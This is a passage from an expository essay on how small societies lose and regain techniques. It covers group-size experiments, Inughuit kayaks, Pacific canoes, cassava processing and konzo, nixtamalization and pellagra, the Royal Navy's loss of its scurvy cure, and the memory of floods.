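In a laboratory experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. All the players saw how to make a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a complicated fishing net, which earned more. Smaller groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead. Players could see how well others had done and choose whom to copy. Group size made a difference even though they did not always choose the best player.

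Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) had people learn to reproduce a complicated image with unfamiliar software and pass on what they had learned through ten generations of participants. Some could learn from one member of the previous generation and others from five. By the tenth generation, even the weakest participant with five teachers did better than the best with one. In a second experiment, the first generation learned climbing knots from an expert. Skill then declined in both conditions, but people with five teachers kept more of it. The second experiment is closer to Henrich's proposal for Tasmania because participants began with a good technique and lost some of it.

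Other experiments had different results. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Among these groups, planes improved over the generations only when people saw one participant's work. Those who saw more had better planes available to copy but did not benefit, possibly because they could not keep so many designs in mind. People who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one participant's work.

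The difference may lie in the task. A person can improve a paper plane by trial and error, because each throw shows how well the design flies. A beginner tying an unfamiliar knot gets much less feedback. If so, Henrich's model applies best to skills that people can hardly improve by themselves. However, all these experiments are short, and their groups are tiny compared with 800 learners. They show that having few people to learn from can cause losses, but they don't establish whether a population of several thousand is too small to maintain some skill it needs.

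### The dispute today

The two sides still disagree. *Expanding the causal menu*, a recent paper on the evolution of human behaviour, cites a review by Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of the tests went against the population-size hypothesis. It also reports that among hunter-gatherers, risk is a better predictor of complex tools than population density. But Henrich's objection that population density is a poor measure of how many people learn from one another still applies to many of the tests in the review, and other researchers still build models that assume the hypothesis.

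Some newer work focuses on a population's structure rather than its size. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarizes the mixed findings on size. Toolkits in Oceania and rates of invention in cities tend to increase with population, but music and language do not clearly change faster in larger populations, and large groups are sometimes less inventive than small ones. It also cites theoretical studies in which how people are connected matters more than how many there are. On that view, we could learn little about Tasmania's risk of losing a skill from its population size unless we also knew which bands met, how often, and whether a young person in one could spend long enough with an expert in another to learn from them.

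## Loss when the people who know a technique die

If only three people in a village of 500 can build boats, their deaths can end boat-building there within weeks, whereas losing a skill through copying errors takes generations.

### How a technique ends up in few hands

Some techniques take so long to learn that it makes little sense for everyone to learn them. If a family needs a new boat only once in ten or fifteen years, two or three builders can supply a small island, so their neighbours never learn the craft. Rivers noted that well-made adzes disappeared from parts of Indonesia when the small group of people who made them died.

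Secrecy can further reduce the number of people who know a technique. Among the Aleut, who live on the islands west of Alaska, only a few men had the secret knowledge that whale hunting required. An expert may earn payment and respect from a secret and would lose some of both by teaching it freely, even though an extra pupil makes the community safer.

Many societies also divide work by sex. On Little Diomede, an island in the Bering Strait, women sewed but never carved, and only men hunted sea mammals. This halves the number of people who know a technique, but it matters more that people who do the same work face the same dangers. Malaurie found in *The French Geographical Expedition to Thule, 1950-1951* that death rates among Inughuit men in north-west Greenland rose rapidly from the age of 18 because of hunting accidents. One storm could drown most of a camp's hunters and leave nearly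 all its women alive. The women would have watched men repair harpoons and might manage a rough version, but building a kayak from memory would be much harder.

### The arithmetic of a few experts

Suppose three people know a technique, and each has a 20% chance of dying without training a pupil. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that all three die without training a pupil is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. If those who do train pupils always train enough to bring the number back to three, the community faces the same risk in every generation. Over 50 generations, the chance of losing the technique is 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%.

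An epidemic makes the deaths dependent, because it can kill all the experts and their pupils at once. The last column of the table adds a 2% chance per generation of an epidemic that does this:

| Experts in each generation | Chance of loss per generation, independent deaths | Chance of loss over 50 generations | The same, with epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | almost certain | almost certain |
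| 2 | 4% | 87% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 33% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | practically nil | 64% |

Without epidemics, increasing the number of experts from three to five cuts the chance of losing the technique over 50 generations by a factor of about twenty. The same increase helps only a little when there are epidemics, and going from five to ten hardly helps at all, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from epidemics.

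Few epidemics kill such a large share of people. An epidemic that each expert had a 20% chance of surviving would kill everyone in a group of three about half the time (0.8^3), but everyone in a group of ten only about one time in nine (0.8^10). So having many experts still helps, especially if some live where the disease may not reach. But master craftsmen tend to be old, so a disease that kills mainly old people threatens a craft more than its total death toll suggests.

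Besides disease, an accident can kill many experts at once. For his North Pole expeditions of 1905–06 and 1908–09, the American explorer Robert Peary took about 50 Inughuit north by ship each time, out of a population of fewer than 300. *Living on the Edge* (LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent 2016) quotes his boast that he had chosen "the pick and flower of the hunters of the whole tribe". He also relied on the hunters' wives to sew the expedition's fur clothing. So the best hunters and many skilled seamstresses spent two winters aboard or beside a single ship frozen into the ice. Malaurie judged that the whole group would have been doomed if many of those on the 1905–06 expedition had not come back.

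### Canoe-makers in the Pacific

After the canoe-makers of the Torres Islands, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, died out, the islanders used bamboo rafts, which Rivers reported were nearly useless for fishing. They presumably lived mainly from their gardens, but they had lost most of the food they could have caught offshore and an easy way to travel between islands.

Canoe-makers do much of their work in the open, so many islanders must have watched them, yet nobody took over the work. Rivers conjectured that the loss of ritual authority mattered as much as the loss of skill. In much of Oceania, making a canoe was partly a religious act, and the builder performed rites to protect the people who would sail in it. A man who had watched closely might have been able to hollow out a hull, but without the right to perform the rites, he could not have made a canoe that others dared to use.

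If Rivers was right, a community can lose a technique while some members still have most of the practical knowledge. The number of people who understand a craft would then overstate how safe it is, because only those with the authority to practise it can keep it going. His conjecture is plausible, but he inferred the islanders' reasons after the event. Many islanders had died of introduced diseases or been taken away by labour recruiters in the nineteenth century, so there may also have been too few men to build and crew large canoes.

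The loss was not always permanent. At Lakon, on the island of Gaua in the nearby Banks Islands, people had also stopped making canoes but later learned to make them again. They must have acquired any authority the work required or done without it. They presumably had neighbours who still made canoes, so they would have had models to copy and people to ask.

People in south-west Malekula, further south in Vanuatu, recovered only part of what they had lost. Deacon (1934) reported in *Malekula* that the great sea-going canoes and the overseas trading voyages were gone, and that people travelled along the coast in small dugouts or European-style boats. Small outrigger canoes had been unknown there thirty years earlier. People said that men had brought the idea home after working as recruited labourers on other islands, although labour recruitment may also have contributed to the loss of crafts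 in some places.

Deacon's account also shows that the use of rafts does not prove that a society lost its small canoes. In south-west Malekula, rafts had been the only small vessels in earlier times, when people also had large canoes. People there had never had small canoes, so a visitor who took the rafts for a poor substitute for lost ones would have been wrong. The same could be partly true of the Torres Islands, where some of the rafts may be as old as the canoes.

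In Polynesia, too, the large vessels built by specialists were the ones that disappeared. Builders there had high rank, their own patron gods and, on some islands, their own religious meeting places. By 1840, Samoans no longer had large double canoes, although earlier generations had made long ocean voyages in them. People in Tonga and Fiji still used such canoes then, so the technique survived elsewhere in the region.

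The humblest Samoan canoe, a small dugout called the *paopao*, lasted much better. In *The Disappearance Of Canoes In Polynesia*, the Māori anthropologist Te Rangi Hiroa (1942) recalled a Samoan master-builder leaving it out when he listed the types of canoe that people had once made. When Te Rangi Hiroa pointed this out, the builder gave him a withering look and asked whether the *paopao* was a canoe at all. Fishermen inside the reef still used it every day. It was probably simple enough to survive without master-builders, and the builder's scorn suggests that it had little to do with their rank or rites. But need may explain the difference just as well, since Samoans still fished the lagoon after they had given up long voyages.

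### The Inughuit without kayaks

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, are the best-documented case of a small society losing several important tools and later getting them back. *The Polar Eskimo Population, Thule District, North Greenland* (Gilberg, 1976) compares their strip of coast in north-west Greenland to an island in an ocean of ice. Glaciers separate it from the rest of Greenland to the north and south, and the ice cap lies to the east. Malaurie writes that the Inughuit seem to have had no regular contact with the west coast after 1600.

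In 1818 the British explorer John Ross reached the Inughuit while looking for the Northwest Passage. His interpreter, a West Greenlander named Hans Zakaeus, learned from local hunters that no Western ship had reached them before. The Inughuit then had no kayaks or bows and arrows, and they lacked some kinds of fishing gear. Their ancestors, who came from the west in the thirteenth century, had known how to make all of these.

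The usual explanation for the loss is an epidemic. In the version Levy retells, disease struck in the 1820s and killed many older people, whose knowledge was lost. The group then shrank for decades, until it relearned the skills from other Inuit around 1862.

*Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent 2016) dates the loss of kayaks and bows to before Ross's visit in 1818, so an epidemic in the 1820s cannot have caused it. An earlier one could have, and LeMoine and colleagues think that a massive epidemic probably did cut the population suddenly and that this led to the losses. No written record of it exists, because there was nobody to write one. The best support for it is that disease, famine and accidents are known to have quickly devastated other small Arctic communities.

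A rival explanation is that the Inughuit ran out of wood. Their land has no trees, so they depended on driftwood for kayak frames. During the Little Ice Age, a cold period that lasted into the nineteenth century, more sea ice may have kept driftwood from reaching them. It would also have left fewer weeks of open water for kayaking. Even in the twentieth century, by Gilberg's account, the kayak season lasted only from July to September. On this view, people stopped building kayaks because they lacked wood and needed kayaks less, and they lost the knowledge of how to build them afterwards.

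Scarce wood explains the loss of the kayak better than the loss of the bow, because Arctic hunters can make bows from antler. Whalers and explorers traded with the Inughuit increasingly often after 1818, giving them another possible source of wood, but they still had no kayaks forty years later. This is only limited evidence against a wood shortage, because most of the early visits were brief and the ships may have left little timber suitable for a frame.

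The remains of a kayak have helped date the loss. The Danish explorer Lauge Koch found them in 1921 at Morris Bay in Washington Land, north of where the Inughuit live. In *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015) radiocarbon-dated pieces of caribou antler from the kayak and found them surprisingly recent. They argue that the kayak belonged to a local tradition that lasted until shortly before the colonial period. In *The Morris Bay Kayak* (Walls, Knudsen and Larsen, 2016), they reconstructed its frame, compared its parts and tools with other finds from the region, and worked out the skills a hunter would have needed to use it.

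If the find is dated correctly, people in the region went on hunting from kayaks through much of the Little Ice Age. That would make it less likely that they slowly gave up kayaks because of the cold, and more likely that they lost them suddenly. But this is a single find, and radiocarbon dates from the last few centuries are imprecise. The find also can't show whether the last builders died or the good driftwood ran out.

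Both explanations may be partly right. If wood had become so scarce that people could build a kayak only every few years, few young men would have learned how. A community that once had ten builders might then have had two or three, and even a modest epidemic could have killed them all. LeMoine and Darwent think that epidemics and environmental change both helped shape Inughuit culture, but few archaeological remains survive from the sixteenth to the nineteenth centuries, when these changes happened.

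### How the techniques came back

In the 1860s a small group of families from Baffin Island, in Canada, reached the Inughuit after a journey of several years led by a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq. Gilberg traces one of the migrants to Southampton Island and the rest to Arctic Bay. The migrants joined the Inughuit and taught them to make kayaks and bows again.

Hans Hendrik, a West Greenlander whose countrymen hunted from kayaks, had arrived before the Baffin Islanders, in the 1850s. Yet historians credit the Baffin Islanders with bringing the technique back. Perhaps Hendrik had no suitable wood, or one man was not enough to persuade and train others. A group of families could build several kayaks, use them in front of everyone and teach their own children and in-laws for years.

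The Inughuit regained the kayak by learning from newcomers who married into their community. Their society did not have to fail and be replaced by better-equipped people for the kayak to return.

### Were the Inughuit failing or managing?

Levy's account implies that the Inughuit were dying out without their lost tools. To test this, one would need reliable population figures from before and after the migrants came, but the early ones are poor. The table shows the main counts that Malaurie lists, including his own:

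| Date | Source | People | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850s | Kane | 140 | incomplete |
| about 1860 | Hayes | 100 | incomplete |
| early 1870s | Bessels | 102 | incomplete |
| 1895 | Peary | 253 | census by name |
| 1906 | Peary | 207 | census |
| 1950 | Malaurie | 302 | census by name |

The recorded numbers fell until the migrants arrived and then more than doubled, but Malaurie warns that the first three figures are only minimums. The Inughuit lived in small groups scattered along a long coast, and a visitor who wintered in one place could easily miss many people. The count may have dropped from 140 to 100 only because Hayes missed more people than Kane did.

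Bessels counted 102 people about ten years after the migrants arrived, so his figure is no evidence of a quick recovery. If his count were complete, the population would have had to grow by about 4% a year to reach 253 by 1895. According to Gilberg's figures, it grew that fast in the 1960s, but by then it was receiving supplies from outside. Malaurie put the growth rate around 1950 at only 0.8% a year. At that rate, the population would have been about 210 in the early 1870s, twice as many as Bessels counted.

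Malaurie gives the only estimate of the population before the loss. He states that archaeological evidence suggests it was similar at the end of the eighteenth century to that of 1895. This is a rough guess, because few remains survive from that time. The figures fit a severe decline after 1800, but they also fit a fairly steady population that outsiders undercounted. The population also fell by about 18% between 1895 and 1906, although the Inughuit had kayaks again by then.

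There is better evidence that they could feed themselves. LeMoine and colleagues describe a way of life based on walrus and on dovekies, small seabirds that nest in huge colonies. Remains at the settlement of Iita from the mid-nineteenth century onwards show the same emphasis on these animals, even after people adopted guns. Kane's and Hayes's expeditions relied on the people of Iita to survive, Kane's before the kayak returned and Hayes's at about that time. The community could therefore get enough food without kayaks to keep stranded explorers alive, though it may still have gone hungry in bad years.

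Some scholars think the migrants were key to the group's survival, because about 38% of the population could trace some ancestry to them a century later. But a small number of newcomers could have produced that figure, since ancestry spreads quickly in a small population. A century is about four generations, and each person has sixteen great-great-grandparents. If only 3% of the people in that generation were migrants and everyone married at random, about 39% of people four generations later would have at least one migrant among those sixteen (1 − 0.97^16). This is only a rough check, because people do not marry at random.

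The Inughuit were probably managing, but with little margin for disaster. Even in 1950, when they had kayaks, rifles and a trading station, Malaurie thought their numbers precarious because one bad epidemic could undo decades of growth. People could clearly live on that coast without the kayak. The coast may have supported fewer people without it, but the early counts are too poor for us to know.

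### Losses that come in bursts

The Inughuit had lost a boat, a weapon and fishing gear by the time Ross met them. *Evolution in Leaps* (2015), by Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman, describes a model that can produce such clusters of losses. People in the model occasionally invent something wholly new, and more often invent tools that build on it or combine existing ones. The society can also lose tools, and is more likely to when its population is small.

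Kolodny and colleagues then model a subgroup, such as a society's healers, that alone knows a set of related techniques. Because the subgroup is much smaller than the society, it is more likely to die out by chance, and all its techniques are lost with it. In this model, a society's "effective cultural population size" can be much smaller than its headcount. A change in the environment can also cause a burst of losses by making many tools useless at once.

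*Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations and finds that greater contact between them can produce sudden cultural change. The return of kayaks and bows with one party of migrants looks like an example. Another follow-up, *Game-Changing Innovations*, repeats the point that some sudden changes can arise from the process of invention itself, without any change in climate or human intelligence. The disappearance of several tools at about the same time therefore does not by itself show that the climate changed or a new people arrived.

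Grouping techniques in this way affects whether they are lost together more than how many are lost on average. Take twelve techniques, each known to three people who face the 20% risk used above. Over 50 generations, a society can expect to lose about four of the twelve, whether each technique has its own three experts or the same three people know them all. With separate experts, the society loses techniques one at a time and has about a 99% chance of losing at least one. With shared experts, it has a 67% chance of losing none and a 33% chance of losing all twelve.

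The safer arrangement depends on whether the society can recover from a loss. If it has neighbours who can teach it one missing technique at a time, it is safer for each technique to have its own experts, because the society never has to relearn everything at once. If it is isolated and would die if it lost even one of the twelve techniques, it is safer for the same experts to know them all. The society then has a 67% chance of keeping all twelve, compared with less than 1% with separate experts.

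## Techniques whose users do not know why they work

A society can also lose part of a technique while everyone keeps practising the rest. People who begin to soak a poisonous root too briefly still cook and eat it every day, and the meal may look and taste much the same. If the harm takes weeks or years to appear, eating the root daily won't reveal the mistake.

### Why the harm is hard to trace

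In a badly affected part of Mozambique, Cliff, Nicala and colleagues (1997) found that 30 people in every 1,000 had konzo, a paralysis linked to poorly prepared cassava. Suppose everyone in a village takes the same shortcut when preparing cassava, and 3% are paralysed as a result. If the cases fell at random, a household of six would have an 83% chance of seeing none (0.97^6). About five households in six would save work and notice nothing wrong. The sixth would have someone paralysed, but its neighbours ate the same food and stayed well, so the food would seem an unlikely cause.

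Selection among settlements does little to preserve the technique here. A village where 3% of people cannot walk properly suffers badly, but it seldom fails, so the extra risk of failure, s, stays close to zero. If the shortcut lets people sell more food, the village may do better for some years than a neighbouring village that keeps the full technique.

### Cassava and konzo

Cassava, or manioc, is a South American shrub with starchy roots. Bitter varieties give high yields but contain a lot of linamarin, a compound that can release cyanide. In an undamaged root, linamarin stays inside the cells, away from an enzyme in the cell walls. Grating, pounding or soaking the root breaks the cells, and the enzyme then splits the linamarin. The product releases hydrogen cyanide, most of which escapes as gas. According to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*, crushing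 and sun-drying the roots removes 96–99% of the cyanide compounds.

Henrich gives cassava processing as an example of a technique that people practise well without knowing how it works. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the juice from the solids, boil the juice, and let the solids stand for about two days before baking them. Henrich argues that boiling the roots would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, so a cook who only boiled them would see no reason to do more. In *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, a review of Henrich's book, Collins concludes that people have to take some of what they learn on faith.

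Portuguese traders brought cassava to Africa from the sixteenth century onwards. Many African communities now soak the roots for several days, which removes cyanide effectively. Cutting the soaking short can lead to konzo, which Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, describe as a sudden, permanent stiffness and weakness of the legs. It occurs mainly in women and in children over three, after several weeks of living on high-cyanide cassava.

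A poor diet seems to be the other part of the cause, because the body needs sulphur from protein to make cyanide harmless. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* cites outbreaks in three countries where people of the same ethnic group, living only 5 km from the worst-hit villages, could get fish or game and had almost no konzo. A villager comparing the two places would have had good reason to think cassava was harmless.

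In 1981, during a severe drought, more than 1,000 people in Nampula province in northern Mozambique developed konzo. They were eating almost nothing but cassava, and hungry families were not processing it long enough. The drought may also have raised the amount of cyanide in the roots. Health officials first suspected a virus and learned the extent of the epidemic only after teams had searched for cases for two months. *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region* gives a rate of 34 per 1,000 for one village.

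Mozambican women react to the symptoms they can see. *Making cassava flour safe using the wetting method* reports that when drought brings cyanide poisoning, they start leaving the peeled cassava roots in a heap for about three days before drying them. This is sensible, but it leaves about a sixth of the linamarin in the flour, which is too much to prevent konzo.

The best account of how people came to drop a step is from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, compared villages in Bandundu, where konzo was common, with villages in neighbouring Bas-Zaire, where nobody had reported it. Bandundu women used to soak roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway connected Bandundu to the capital, bringing traders with lorries who wanted roots soaked for only two or three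 nights, because well-soaked ones broke up on the journey. Women in a hurry to sell then cut the soaking to two nights or even one. In individual interviews, nearly all of them said they soaked their own families' roots for three nights, but group discussions showed that in the dry season most families often ate the roots meant for sale.

These women still knew the technique, and they knew some of the danger, because short-soaked roots often gave people headaches and vomiting within hours. They took the risk because they were very poor and prices were good. The connection with paralysis was much less obvious, though health workers had told them about it by the time of the study.

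The number of nights of soaking was not a reliable guide to the danger. Banea and colleagues asked two local women to prepare roots in three hurried ways and measured the cyanide compounds left in the flour. Roots soaked for one night and pounded into small pieces left 26 mg per kilogram, while roots soaked for two nights left 185 mg. The safe limit is 10 mg. The longer-soaked roots were softer and their pieces dried faster, which stopped the enzyme before it had finished.

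In Bas-Zaire, all 20 women interviewed soaked their cassava roots for at least four nights, and nearly all of them mentioned a minimum number of days, which nobody in Bandundu did. The daily food in Bas-Zaire was also *chikwangue*, a steamed paste that can be made only from thoroughly soft roots, so a cook would notice at once if hers had not soaked long enough. But Bas-Zaire was less poor and its cassava sold for a better price, so the rule about a minimum may explain little of the long soaking.

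Shortcuts can outlast the emergency that led to them. Cliff and colleagues report that war in Mozambique led people to rely on bitter cassava and process it hastily, and that this continued in the first year of peace. Not every konzo outbreak fits this pattern. Bonmarin, Nunga and Perea (2002) found 237 people with konzo in one part of the Congo, where every village processed cassava the same way and the method had not changed over time.

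Published reports up to 2009 add up to 6,788 cases of konzo, but Nzwalo and Cliff cite an unofficial figure of 100,000 in the Congo alone in 2000. Most cases occur in remote places, and people have mistaken konzo for polio or blamed it on sorcery.

Villages can recover without going back to long soaking. In the "wetting method", a cook dampens the cassava flour and spreads it in a thin layer for a few hours so that the remaining cyanide escapes. In *Control of konzo in DRC using the wetting method on cassava flour*, Banea, Nahimana and colleagues describe teaching this method to all the women in Kay Kalenge, the largest of four affected villages. The cyanide content of the women's flour fell below 10 parts per million.

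### Maize and pellagra

Maize spread beyond Mesoamerica without the technique that made it safe as a staple. Mesoamerican cooks boil the kernels with wood ash or slaked lime, a mineral powder, then steep them overnight, wash them and grind them into dough. Some benefits of this process, called nixtamalization, are easy to see. *Mycotoxins during the Processes of Nixtamalization and Tortilla Production* describes how it softens the kernels and loosens their hulls.

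Treating maize with alkali has the hidden benefit of preventing pellagra, a disease that causes inflamed skin, diarrhoea and dementia, and can kill. Pellagra comes from a lack of niacin (vitamin B3) and of tryptophan, an amino acid the body can turn into niacin. Maize contains niacin, but mostly in a chemically bound form. *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1* estimates that the body can use only 25–30% of the bound niacin in cereals. Alkali breaks the bond, and in tests cited by *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe*, it freed between 8% and 65% of the total niacin.

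That may not be the whole explanation. *Extrusion and nixtamalization conditions influence the magnitude of change in the nutrients* notes that ordinary boiling also frees niacin, and reports a conclusion that lime-treated maize protects people because it has a better balance of amino acids. Mesoamerican cooks have relied for many centuries on a technique whose chemistry is still disputed.

Europeans took maize home and ground and cooked it much like their own cereals. They had mills that could grind dry kernels, so they probably saw no point in softening them with lime first. People who also ate meat, milk or beans came to no harm, but poor families who lived mostly on maize developed pellagra. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal published the earliest description of the disease in 1763, and it later appeared in Italy, France, central Europe and Romania.

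Pellagra became epidemic in the southern United States in the early twentieth century. A common estimate is three million cases and 100,000 deaths by 1940. Many doctors suspected an infection or a poison in spoiled maize. *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* recounts that by 1915 the American doctor Joseph Goldberger had shown through experiments on people that a dietary deficiency caused the disease. About two decades later, Conrad Elvehjem and colleagues extracted the missing substance from liver and identified it as niacin.

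Americans got rid of pellagra mainly by eating a more varied diet and adding niacin to flour, and few took up nixtamalization. In parts of Africa, neither remedy reached everyone who needed it. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* describes patients in south-western Tanzania in the late 1970s whom doctors cured within days with cheap injections of B vitamins. The patients typically fell ill again at the end of the next dry season, when they had only stored maize to eat. As recently as 2024, *Developing an Acceptable Nixtamalised Maize Product for South African Consumers* described nixtamalization as not widely recognised in Africa.

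Mexican cooks never stopped treating maize with alkali, and Italian peasants had never learned to, so neither group forgot the technique. Pellagra is better evidence that a technique can survive where it began and still not spread with the crop that requires it.

### Scurvy and the Royal Navy

The Royal Navy, by contrast, had a cure for scurvy and lost it. Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C. Old wounds reopen, gums swell, teeth loosen, and the patient eventually dies. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested six treatments on pairs of sailors with the disease, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The navy began issuing lemon juice to the whole fleet in 1795. Fifty years later, a reviewer of *Observations on Scurvy, Especially with Reference to Its Pathological Anatomy* wrote that scurvy had practically disappeared from the navy since 1795 but was still common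 on merchant ships.

In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. When Harriette Chick and colleagues tested the two in 1918, they found that fresh lime juice gave only about a quarter as much protection against scurvy as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was almost useless. Few people would have thought the change risky when it was made, because naval doctors had long recommended "limes or lemons" interchangeably. Many also thought that the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, and lime juice is at least as sour as lemon juice.

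Some of the navy's confidence in preserved juice dated from the previous century. Gillespie's *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer* describes a Dutch ship captured in 1782 with more than 1,200 gallons of lime juice in casks. His hospital used some of it and found it almost as good as fresh juice. However, the article praised the juice as a dressing for ulcers, and success as a dressing shows little about whether drinking it prevents scurvy.

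The change to limes left the navy without an effective cure for scurvy, but it did no obvious harm at first. Scurvy usually takes a month or more to develop, and steamships now reached port before most crews had gone that long without fresh food.

Polar expeditions needed a remedy for scurvy. In 1875 George Nares led two naval ships towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice on board. Scurvy crippled his sledging parties the next spring, and he gave up and came home. An official inquiry blamed him for sending out the sledges without lime juice, but the juice would probably have done the men little good. Meanwhile, other explorers stayed healthy on fresh meat, which was hard to explain for anyone who believed in lime juice. Fresh meat contains some vitamin C when eaten raw or lightly cooked.

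Doctors had several possible causes of scurvy to choose from and kept finding support for the wrong ones. On an Arctic voyage in the 1850s, the crew of HMS *Investigator* went two and three-quarter years before scurvy appeared. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 notice of a book by the ship's surgeon, attributed the delay to measures including dry decks, flannel next to the skin and cheerfulness. The men had also been drinking lemon juice. In 1868 a medical journal's *Items* column reported experiments on frogs and dogs that seemed to support an old theory that salt caused the disease. By 1900 the editorial *The Lime-Juice Ration* was calling the value of vegetable food and lime juice "an article of medical faith", and many polar doctors believed that tainted tinned meat caused scurvy.

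Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition (1901–04) prepared carefully for scurvy. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* notes that its planners discussed scurvy much more than frostbite or snow blindness, partly because people associated the disease with dirt and thought it shameful. Scurvy broke out anyway in 1902. The men recovered after they began eating fresh seal, but they had also stopped eating the tinned food suspected of causing the disease, so their recovery did not settle the argument over its cause.

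The answer came from experiments on guinea pigs, which, like humans and unlike most animals, cannot make their own vitamin C. *Scurvy*, a history of the disease, describes the experiments, which the Norwegians Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich published from 1907. Guinea pigs fed only on grain or bread developed the same damage as human patients. Cabbage, carrots, raw potatoes, apples or lemon juice prevented or cured it, and drying or cooking the food weakened the effect. Researchers could now test a food against scurvy within weeks instead of waiting to see whether the disease broke out on an expedition.

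Losing the cure for scurvy probably killed few people, because by then hardly anyone lived for months without fresh food. Many doctors in 1900 still recommended fresh fruit and vegetables, but the theory behind their advice was one of several, and the juice that was supposed to support it had stopped working.

### Do people understand what they improve?

People can develop good techniques without knowing why they work. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues had French students try to speed up a wheel that rolled down a track. They could move a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their results to the next student in a chain of five. Average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of 154, but later students were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

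Other researchers thought the test was at fault. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues noticed that every question offered the answer "no difference", which was always wrong and could have hidden what the students had learned. Using longer tests without that option, they found that understanding rose along with speed. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues then ran the task with 90 people in Gothenburg. Participants' written explanations of the wheel improved over the first four generations, and better explanations were associated with faster wheels.

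These replications suggest that Derex's students did learn something about the wheel. They do not show that understanding made the wheels faster, because people may have gained that understanding by handling good ones. In all three experiments, people saw the result of each attempt immediately, so the task is a poor model of removing cyanide from a root.

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied whether people understand the techniques they use, working outside the laboratory with the Hadza of Tanzania, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (Arizona State University, 2021) reports that Harris and Wood asked 64 skilled bow-makers how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise, including whether a heavier draw would make the arrow faster. The men understood some of these effects but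 not others, and older men knew no more than younger ones. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Men who make and use bows all their lives understand them only in part, so cooks are unlikely to work out the cause of a disease that appears weeks after the meal.

### Whether understanding protects a technique

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who know why a technique works should be able to adapt it when their materials or surroundings change. They can also tell which steps are safe to skip. It is harder to find evidence that passing on such knowledge improves results. In a fishing game in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, groups in stable conditions mostly told their successors which bait to use, while groups in changing conditions told them which fish to aim for.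 Advice about fish was better when baits stopped working, but only the groups in stable conditions improved over six generations.

A wrong or partial theory can be worse than none. Some of Derex's students also inherited a written theory from the person before them. If it covered only one of the two things that made the wheel fast, they understood that one better than students with no theory did, but understood the other worse. The navy's belief in acid did similar damage, because it gave officials a reason to think that one sour juice was as good as another. A navy that had simply insisted on Mediterranean lemons, as the women of Bas-Zaire insisted on four nights, would have kept its cure.

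But strict rules work only under the conditions in which people developed them. Nzwalo and Cliff warn that drought can raise the cyanide in cassava so far that even the full traditional method leaves too much. A community that followed its rule could still have an outbreak of konzo, and could not work out from the rule what to change. The women of Kay Kalenge could use the wetting method without knowing any chemistry, but the researchers who taught it to them needed a way to measure the cyanide in the flour.

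## Techniques needed once in a lifetime or less

Decades can pass without a tsunami or a famine, so someone who doesn't know how to survive one may never discover their ignorance. Until the emergency comes, nobody practises the technique or suffers for lacking it. People have no reason to copy a neighbour who knows what to do, and selection cannot favour settlements where the knowledge survives.

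Suppose that after a disaster everyone in a village of 800 knows what to do in the next one, and that the share who know halves every 25 years. After a century, one in sixteen still knows, or 50 people. That may be enough to save the village if they speak up and the others believe them. After 250 years, probably nobody knows.

When the disaster comes, selection acts all at once. Suppose settlements forget the technique at a rate of 2% per generation, and once in 500 years a disaster destroys every settlement without it. By then, twenty generations have passed and about a third of settlements have forgotten the technique (1 − 0.98^20), so they all fail together. In a less deadly disaster, some people in unprepared villages survive and learn from the experience what their grandparents had forgotten, but this knowledge will last only as long as they can pass it on.

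### Building above the flood line

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked for this kind of forgetting by studying where people founded new villages. They chose seven extreme floods of the Vltava, which runs through Prague, between 1118 and 1845. They dated the founding of 1,293 Czech towns and villages from written records and excavations, and measured how high each centre stood above the nearest watercourse. They then compared places founded in the 25 years before each flood with places founded in each of the two 25-year periods after it.

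In the first generation after a flood, people founded their settlements on higher ground. In the second, they founded them at about the same height as before the flood, and there was no clear change in the third and fourth. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and call the idea of knowledge handed down from the distant past "a myth".

The evidence doesn't show that people who founded villages near water had forgotten the last great flood. They needed water every day, while a great flood comes once in several generations, so they may have remembered the flood and accepted the risk, as Fanta and colleagues acknowledge. Fanta and colleagues also found that the share of new settlements inside mapped flood zones did not differ significantly before and after floods, although they could check this for only 252 places. Some of the medieval founding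 dates are also uncertain.

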